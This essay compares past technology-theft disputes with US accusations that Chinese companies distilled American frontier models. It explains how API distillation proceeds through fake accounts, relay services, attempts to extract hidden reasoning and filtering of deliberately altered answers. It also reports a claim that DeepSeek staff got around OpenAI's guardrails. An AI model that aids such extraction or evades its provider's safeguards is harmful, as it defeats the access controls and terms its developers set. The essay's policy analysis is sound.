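# What past technology-theft disputes suggest about the AI race and US–China cooperation on AI safety

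## What is a technology-theft dispute, and what can old cases show about AI?

A technology-theft dispute is a public accusation by a state or firm that a rival took strategic technology without permission, together with the rival's response. States and companies have made such accusations for more than two centuries, over cotton-spinning machines, the atomic bomb, mainframe computers and memory chips. The term applies whether or not the accusation was true. Court rulings or archival records have supported some accusations, others have been discredited, and many remain unsettled.

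In the newest dispute, US agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying American frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), largely through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The two governments are also negotiating on AI safety, and nobody knows yet how the dispute and the talks will end. Most of the older disputes are over, so historians can see whether, after the accusation, the two sides raced harder, shut each other out, or kept working together where both had something to fear.

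### Which acts people call theft

Espionage is the secret collection of protected information, by people or by hacking, for a state or a firm. The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied in person, passing documents from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union, but hackers can work from another continent. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025), a critical history from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes state-sponsored Chinese hacking groups that became notorious for espionage in the mid-2000s.

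Hiring a rival's staff is ordinary business unless the new employees bring secrets with them. By 2003 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had hired 100 people from its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, according to Brazil, and TSMC sued it twice for theft of trade secrets. The line between hiring and theft is hard to draw because the valuable information may be in an employee's memory. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, facts that an employee memorizes on the job can be trade secrets, which the instruction distinguishes from the employee's personal skills.

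Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods or knowledge abroad. A buyer can break them while paying full price. Smugglers carry the goods across the border. In what Brazil calls diversion, the exporter lies about the end user, as when a California broker sold military night-vision equipment to China using shipping papers that named Taiwan. The injured party is the exporting government, since the manufacturer may have made a normal profit.

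Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how it functions and then making one like it. American law allows this even when the original maker relied on trade secrets to build the product, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook. A customer who copies a product after promising not to has broken a contract, but may or may not have taken a trade secret. Imitation through published science, licenses and purchases is also legal. China acquired a great deal of technology this way in the decades after President Nixon's 1972 visit, including torpedoes and anti-tank weapons supplied by the Reagan administration.

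American law has a fairly exact test for these acts. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The U.S. Code (2021), in *Sec. 1839*, adds that the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. Acquiring such a secret is misappropriation if the taker knows, or has reason to know, that somebody used improper means to get it. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. The chapter dates from 1996, but Congress added this list only in 2016, so the boundary is fairly new even within one country.

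Countries have no such shared test to settle the matter. Beijing has complained for decades that American controls exist to hold back China's growth, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping told President Biden that the Chinese people's right to development was inalienable. Brazil notes that Xi left out the usual word "peaceful" and infers that he was claiming a right to buy anything for any purpose, including war. One missing adjective is weak evidence for that. Beijing's complaint does have some support outside China. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis (Kot, 2025), cites an analyst who thought the American chip controls of October 2022 would harm China far more than the stated military concerns could justify. US officials insisted that their target was the Chinese military.

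Whether people call an act theft therefore depends on how they judge the rule it breaks. Those who think a control is legitimate see evading it as close to stealing, while those who think it exists to keep a competitor poor see evasion as self-help. Accusers also tend to group different acts together. Brazil treats smuggling, hacking, recruitment and sales that Washington approved as parts of one Chinese acquisition effort. That may well describe Beijing's strategy, but it doesn't establish which of the acts were wrong.

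### The security dilemma, races, tacit knowledge and safety cooperation

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard statement of the idea, gives the example of the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that large could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, Britain concluded, half correctly in Jervis's view, that it could only be meant for attacking Britain.

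Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state can wait to see what its rival does only if it could survive being cheated. Otherwise, it has to react to the first ambiguous sign. A government that believes theft is eroding its technical lead will also believe it has less time to wait, whether or not it is right about the theft. Kot notes that, for technologies with both civilian and military uses, scholars disagree about whether an export control is defensive, because it protects the seller's assets, or offensive, because it damages the buyer's industry.

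A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up its work for fear that the other will get there first. That fear can be mistaken. The United States built the atomic bomb believing it was racing Nazi Germany, but the Germans decided against a comparable project at roughly the time President Roosevelt gave his initial approval, in October 1941. Dennis observes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that only one party was running. Some writers suspect something similar about AI today. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US–China AI race began as a fiction promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race is among US companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far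 more capable than people) and worry that American haste could provoke it to do so. Kot defends the word "race" in a looser sense, because each country is trying to outdo the other in developing AI and spreading it through its economy, though neither spends abnormal sums on AI weapons.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its atom-smashing machine, but builders elsewhere often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's former students there. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Dennis adds that what counts as tacit changes over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, once depended on the one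 technician in each laboratory with "golden hands," but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

AI has an odd version of this. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model, and anyone with the file containing them can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file for anyone to download. A great deal of skill is built into the file, much as it was into the DNA machine, but the file doesn't include the skill of training the next model.

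Safety cooperation is joint work or shared knowledge meant to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control, as distinct from sharing capabilities. The clearest example is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Helping a rival fit these locks makes an unauthorized launch less likely without adding to the rival's firepower. Other safety technology is harder to share without revealing secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that sharing more complex technology required closer technical contact and more trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. The lab-to-lab program, a series of exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, faced that problem,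 and so does any inspection scheme open enough to prove compliance.

### The cases and what to follow in them

An accusation can affect four things, and one can change without the others. The first is trust, the expectation that the other side will keep a bargain, which Jervis counts among the main conditions for cooperation. The second is the intensity of the race, which is better judged by money, staff and deadlines than by speeches. Kot uses a useful test from the analyst Paul Scharre, who calls a rivalry an arms race only when two or more countries' military spending grows at abnormal rates.

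The third is controls, meaning secrecy laws, export rules, and limits on who may study or work where. These can also affect parties outside the dispute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, cut Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project, off from American nuclear information. The last is later cooperation, meaning agreements and exchanges that the two sides actually carried out, especially on safety. Cooperation can survive a collapse in trust if both sides fear the same accident, and controls can tighten without changing the pace of anyone's research.

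| Date | Accuser | Accused | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780s–1810s | Britain | American mill founders and emigrant British mechanics | Cotton-spinning machines, power looms |
| 1945–1951 | United States, Britain, Canada | Soviet Union | Atomic bomb |
| 1950–1955 | United States | Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California | Rocketry |
| 1982 | IBM, US Justice Department | Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | Mainframe computers |
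| 1999 | A committee of the US Congress | China | Nuclear warhead designs |
| 2003–2009 | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China) | Chipmaking processes |
| 2014–2015 | US Justice Department | Five Chinese military officers | Trade secrets in nuclear power, metals and solar energy |
| 2017–2018 | Micron, US Justice Department | UMC (Taiwan) and Fujian Jinhua (China) | Memory chips |
| 2025 onward | American AI companies, US agencies | Chinese AI companies | Frontier models |

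The table shows only who accused whom, not whether the accused were guilty. Americans were the accused in the oldest case and the accusers in nearly all the others. The accused include companies from Japan, an American ally.

### What the old cases cannot show

Famous cases are a biased sample of technology thefts. A theft becomes famous when someone detects it and makes it public, and the technology turns out to matter. The historical record therefore omits undetected spying, copying that led nowhere, and disputes that companies settled quietly. Omitting failed copying makes copying look more useful than it usually is, and omitting quiet settlements makes disputes look more destructive.

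Writers on AI narrow the sample further because so many of them compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz found 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no historical analogy perfectly captures AI, but chooses nuclear arms control partly because it offers the fullest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements. Studying a case where rivals reached agreements is a sensible way to learn how such agreements work, but it can't show how often rivals reach them.

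Any estimate of the time Soviet spies saved in the 1940s also depends on a guess about what would have happened without them. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, offers a partial remedy by noting that all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, which allows some comparison among them. Such comparisons are rarely possible for the years after an accusation of theft. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the failed postwar attempt to put atomic energy under international control as close to a single observation. They advise looking less at how it ended than at the moments within it that show how officials took in information and formed beliefs.

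Accusations also tend to coincide with other shocks, so any later decline in relations has at least two possible explanations. Britain arrested Fuchs in February 1950, between the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and the start of the Korean War in June 1950. The congressional report on Chinese theft of warhead designs came out in May 1999, the same month that American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Causes are also hard to separate in the AI race. Washington restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so the Chinese spending on AI models that followed could be a reaction to either.

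The last limit is that outsiders often cannot see the evidence. Intelligence agencies protect their sources, often for decades. American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that helped expose Fuchs, but the public learned of those decrypts only in 1995. An outsider in 1950 could not have checked the best evidence for the charge against him, which was true. Outsiders today have the same problem with charges that may or may not be true. The accused side's papers are often closed too. Zaidi and Dafoe rely heavily on American material because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

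### What would count as a lesson for AI

A finding from an old case can reasonably be applied to AI if we can explain step by step why it held and check that each step still holds for AI. By Ord's account, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the Second World War, but their effort to control the supply could not work in the long run because low-grade ore is abundant. The lesson is that control of an input holds while the input stays scarce, not that controls fail in general. Judging whether advanced chips will stay scarce requires evidence about chips, which the uranium case does not provide.

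Checking the steps will rule out some attractive lessons. Zaidi and Dafoe list several relevant differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies build AI, whereas states built the bomb, and AI research is more public, more international and harder for outsiders to verify. They also point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a state can reliably strike back after an attack, while AI has no obvious plateau of that kind. If nuclear rivals calmed down after the country that copied the technology caught up, the plateau may be the reason, so we can't count on the same calm in AI.

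A pattern also deserves more weight if it appears in both company and nuclear disputes than if it appears in nuclear disputes alone. The company disputes resemble AI in who does the work, while the nuclear disputes are closer to AI in what governments think is at stake. Warning against a policy takes less evidence than recommending one. Hatz observes that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair, but it only helps identify what to avoid.

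Rendall and colleagues report a claim that espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. Old cases can partly test this by showing how long various leads lasted after a known theft and what the copier still had to build, but they cannot show how long stolen model weights stay valuable when competing models improve every few months.

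## What are the United States and China accusing each other of in AI?

US officials accuse Chinese AI companies of opening false accounts with American competitors, putting millions of questions to their models and training Chinese models on the answers, a technique called distillation. The fullest public statement of this accusation is a joint advisory published on September 8 by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). Chinese officials reply that developers everywhere train models on the output of other models, and that Washington objects only when Chinese companies do it. The two governments therefore disagree about both what happened and whether it would count as theft.

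### How distillation through a paid interface works

Anyone who wants to copy a model first needs access to it. American AI companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a question and receive the model's answer. The model runs on the company's own computers, so the weights stay there, and the customer pays by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than the average word. The leading American developers do not serve China, but Chinese customers get around this through relay businesses known in the trade as transfer stations, which forward a question from an account in a permitted country and pass back the answer. A customer who uses one is not necessarily distilling anything, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP. Plenty of Chinese programmers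 presumably just want a good coding assistant.

The copier then writes questions in the area where its own model is weak, such as debugging software, and stores the answers. Answers that show the reasoning are the most useful, because bare results don't show a student model how to reach them. American companies hide or condense their models' reasoning partly for that reason, and the NSA, CISA and FBI list attempts to extract it among the Chinese companies' advanced tactics. Next, the copier throws out wrong answers and looks for any that the provider may have spoiled on purpose, since the agencies advise American companies to alter their replies subtly when they suspect copying.

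The last step is training the student. In the textbook version of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described in 2015, the student is trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Paid interfaces rarely reveal those probabilities. The copier usually has only a question x and the teacher's finished answer y, so training changes the student's weights to raise log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the student would produce that answer, summed over all the stored pairs. With enough good pairs, the student comes to answer similar questions much as the teacher would.

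*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly published an account of how they took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to reuse the results of one expensive query. Even the expensive queries cost little by the industry's standards. A billion tokens of output from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models on the agencies' list, costs $15,000 at Anthropic's list price.

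Distillation makes the student model better at the kinds of questions the copier asked. The student does not gain the teacher's weights, design or training know-how, and it won't match the teacher on everything. The copier also needs a capable model to start from, and chips to train and run it. Sources disagree about how much of China's recent progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

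### Weights, trade secrets and chips

Stealing a frontier model's weights takes a break-in or an insider's help. The thief gets the whole model at once, but not the skill to train the next one. A company that distills a frontier model gets a weaker model, but one that it trained itself and can keep improving.

Stolen trade secrets about training help a rival build its own models but don't give it a finished one. The best-known AI case to reach a verdict involved secrets of this kind. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than two thousand pages on the company's AI chips and on the software that joins thousands of those chips into one supercomputer, while he was setting up an AI company in China. He copied material from company files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. His lawyers argued that the documents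 were not really secret because so many Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

The espionage counts required proof that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, and prosecutors cited his application to a Shanghai talent program. That does not show that Beijing sent him. Still, a jury heard both sides and examined the files, and nobody has yet done the same for the distillation accusations.

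Smuggled chips give the buyer no knowledge of anyone's model, but they supply the computing power that distillation still requires, so the two practices complement each other. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) estimates that the smuggled hardware is worth billions of dollars and treats model weights, training know-how, chips and distillation as separate problems. In speeches, politicians often describe all four simply as theft.

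### From OpenAI's complaint to the September advisory

In January 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, as o1 did, and that rivaled the best American systems. Within days, OpenAI told journalists it had seen signs of distillation. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published that April by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In a statement to the committee, reproduced by AMAC, a conservative association of older Americans, OpenAI had said that DeepSeek employees got around the guardrails on OpenAI's models to develop reasoning abilities at lower cost. Outside experts disagreed at the time about how DeepSeek had trained the model, according to Tech Policy Press's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

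DeepSeek has denied the central charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published accounts of attempts to copy their models. Anthropic gave the most detailed numbers. In February and June it attributed the following exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, as SCSP tabulates them:

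| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Anthropic counted about 49,000 fraudulent accounts in all and tied nearly 25,000 of them to operators affiliated with Alibaba between April 22 and June 5. SCSP cautions that these are a company's allegations and that the rows cover different periods. Not every exchange is necessarily training material.

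The White House made the same accusation on April 23, 2026, in a memorandum from its Office of Science and Technology Policy known as NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the office cited government information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, and promised to share intelligence with American companies and consider penalties. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

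By summer the complaints had become more specific. Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and on July 22 a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and say that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

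Later statements add less evidence than their number suggests. In a joint report with the select committee on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." The committees held their own briefings but also drew on the September advisory, so their report is only partly independent of it.

### How well the advisory holds up

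The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model R1 is built on. A quick check against release dates shows that the list is wrong.

| Date | American models on the DeepSeek list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
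| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Update of R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Update of V3 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Experimental update of V3 |
| December 2025 | | Further update of V3 |

Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1 came out. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" don't exactly match any OpenAI product. GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about eight, so neither can have contributed to R1 or its May update. On a generous reading, "V3 models" could include the versions DeepSeek released up to December 2025, and GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have contributed to one of those. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls outside the agencies' time frame, which ends in mid-2025.

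The DeepSeek list also omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher model for anyone training a reasoning model in late 2024. In 2025, OpenAI suggested more or less that DeepSeek had copied o1. If the agencies have evidence of this, they left out the one item that would have fit the dates.

The Moonshot list has a different problem. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under a license that lets anyone download, modify and build on it. Training on its output takes nothing that OpenAI had withheld, yet the model appears beside closed models in a document about the extraction of "restricted proprietary" capabilities. The Fable charge against Moonshot is at least consistent with the dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the White House made its accusation six weeks later. That is enough time to gather answers and do a last round of training,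 but not to build a model from scratch.

These errors don't show that the six companies are innocent. An agency analyst could have carelessly merged several campaigns into one list, and the underlying records may be better. Outsiders can't tell, because for DeepSeek and Moonshot the agencies name models and skills but provide no account logs or sample exchanges. The errors do make the document's unsupported claims less credible.

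One such sentence is the claim that distillation is "not a supplement" but the "critical core" of these companies' work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can do something on a large scale without depending on it, and the scale varies enormously. Anthropic attributed nearly two hundred times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, the company the agencies discuss first, though DeepSeek may have drawn more heavily on other providers. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. At the list price above, a billion tokens would add well under one percent to that figure. If the agencies mean the cost of the American research behind the data, the grievance is fair, but OpenAI or Anthropic paid that cost, not DeepSeek. DeepSeek had already disclosed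 in its technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." In American intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent, and awareness is a much weaker claim than direction. Awareness in a broad sense seems almost certain. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a review of more than 80 papers and patents, found that the researchers using output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models worked for the military itself. Evidence of direction is harder to find. Reuters' later review found government documents that encourage distillation in general, but none that tells companies to distill American models.

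### China's answer

On September 9, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use to learn from one another's models, and accused Washington of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry also warned that it would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

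Some of this is right, and the American agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. They object to the false accounts, the evasion of regional blocks and the breach of terms of use, which the ministry's reported remarks do not address. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Most developers who distill models have not accepted such terms under a false name.

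The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies distill Chinese models. That may well be true, but leading Chinese models are open-weight and often have permissive licenses, so the two cases are comparable only where an American company also broke a license.

The charge of a double standard is stronger for the data that American companies started with. News organizations, artists and other creators are suing them for training on their work without permission or payment. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The ruling suggests that distillation could be judged the same way, so that learning from someone's text may be permissible even when the way of obtaining it is not. American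 companies can invoke that principle against transfer stations only if they also accept it for pirated books.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at the Chengdu meetings they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete. The two governments could therefore reach a deal over methods such as fake accounts, if they can agree on which methods are improper.

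### Why the law is unsettled

The technique of distillation is not illegal, as Reuters states, but it is unclear whether American law prohibits the methods used to carry it out. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the law on economic espionage covers adversarial distillation.

Each law has a gap. The computer fraud law punishes access without authorization, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to use a system do not break that law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a competing model seems to be in much the same position. A customer who returns under a false name after the company has banned them is easier to prosecute. Copyright law may not help either, because the US Copyright Office does not register text written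 without human authorship, so an American company may own no copyright in the answers that the copier collected.

An economic espionage charge requires a trade secret, as defined in the U.S. Code. An American company would argue that the Code lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring one. The copier would reply that the company sold its model's answers to anyone who paid, and that studying them is only reverse engineering. Neither argument is clearly stronger, and no court has settled the question. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the accused intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the act would do so, and showing that Beijing was "likely" aware doesn't prove either. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, expects existing law to prove inadequate against large state-backed campaigns.

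One of several bills before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republican congressmen introduced on April 15 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who is extracting capabilities from American models, create a public list of the attackers, and let the president freeze their property. It covers only closed-source models, so it would not apply to copying GPT-oss-20b. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031. In June, the bill's sponsor offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a common way to avoid a separate vote.

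Two Republican and two Democratic senators followed on August 5 with the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which went to the Banking Committee. A third, more modest proposal from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack. By then, three federal agencies had already accused six companies of carrying out distillation attacks.

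The executive branch could act without Congress by putting the companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee was still recommending that Washington penalize illicit extraction. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

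### China's efforts to keep its own companies and founders

The Chinese government also worries about losing AI technology, though it has acted mostly through regulators and travel restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information.

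The Manus case went much further. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. Its Chinese founders had moved their company's headquarters to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal complied with its technology export rules. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

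Beijing objected to Meta's offer because technology developed by Chinese engineers would pass to an American company, although nobody accused Meta of theft, since it had offered to pay and the owners wanted to sell. Beijing still objected after the company being sold moved its headquarters abroad. Washington's chip controls rest on a similar idea, that a government may block a sale even when both the buyer and the seller want it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly also considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If so, Chinese officials think those models contain something worth protecting, even if some of it came from Claude's or GPT's answers.

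## How much does copying help the copier?

Copying usually saves time, but how much depends on what the copier still has to build. Historians generally estimate that espionage sped up the first Soviet atomic bomb by one to two years. East German spying raised productivity by about 15 percent, according to the best study of it, but East Germany still lagged far behind the West. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, but in this case it is much harder to separate the effect of copying from everything else Chinese developers do well.

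### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists understood the basic idea of a bomb before any spy helped them. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. That October a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report that reached a similar conclusion. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap, and with the German army closing in on Moscow, nobody acted on the report. A year later Stalin approved a small research project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The historian David Holloway gives this account in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

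Klaus Fuchs, who went to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, gave Soviet scientists information they could not work out for themselves. Plutonium gives off neutrons spontaneously, so a bomb that fires one piece of it into another would start reacting too early and fizzle. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure and didn't know this until Fuchs told them. He also described in detail the American solution, a ball of plutonium squeezed by explosives. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at the laboratory, separately passed on information about the same design. Soviet scientists copied this design for their first bomb, and Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to do so because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

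The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945 but took almost four more years to test a bomb. In August 1945 its government did not know where to get uranium. Soviet specialists searching occupied Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Historians credit all the spies with saving about as much time. Prospectors did not find the large East German deposits until 1946. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but trouble with the first plutonium reactor helped delay the test until August 1949. The enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

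One reason for the estimate of one to two years is that in September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb of its own design, lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful. Without Fuchs, that might have been the first Soviet bomb. The comparison is rough, and the true saving could be larger, because building the copy taught the designers things they used in their own bomb, or smaller, because it occupied people who could have been working on the Soviet design.

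The Soviet hydrogen bomb program came closer to a controlled experiment, because only one of its two groups saw the stolen material. The Soviet leadership set up the groups after Fuchs gave Moscow the early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb in 1948. Zeldovich's group saw those ideas. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953. The American design that Fuchs had passed on did not work. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Soviet scientists kept trying to build it until early 1954, about three years after the Americans had found a better idea. The theft prompted the Soviet program and gave its physicists more ideas, but a copier who cannot yet tell a good design from a bad one may spend years on the bad one.

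### East German industrial espionage

The bomb was a single project, but East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, spied on much of West German industry for decades. Its foreign branch kept an electronic register of what informants sent back. The register, which survived the fall of the regime by luck, lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate the spying's effect on East German productivity.

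The two economists used the standard equation Y = A·F(K, L), in which a sector's output Y depends on its capital K, its labor L and its total factor productivity A, a measure of how much it produces with given machines and workers. They matched 151,627 of the items to 16 sectors by keyword and tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in sectors that had recently received more information. They allowed for differences in patenting and in how far behind each sector had been at the start.

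Without East Germany's spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as productivity about 15 percent higher than it would have been without the spying, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. In their 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out by looking at informants who stopped reporting, many presumably because they had retired or changed jobs, and the estimated effect got larger. They also found almost no sign of an effect on productivity in other Western countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information.

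The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the draft, the average productivity gap in 1989 was 189 percent and would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. This means the East-to-West ratio would have been about 2 percent lower, compared with 13.3 percent lower in the published article. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, I would not rely on the exact figure.

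Most of the gains came from a small number of high-quality items, and espionage helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level. Electronics received by far the most information and gained a great deal, but it remained far behind. By the draft's estimate, its productivity gap was 416 percent and would have been 562 percent without the spying. In September 1988, two years after the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena had asked the Stasi for samples and documents, East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip, but it never managed to mass-produce it.

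Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by the trade site OODA Loop, said espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader."

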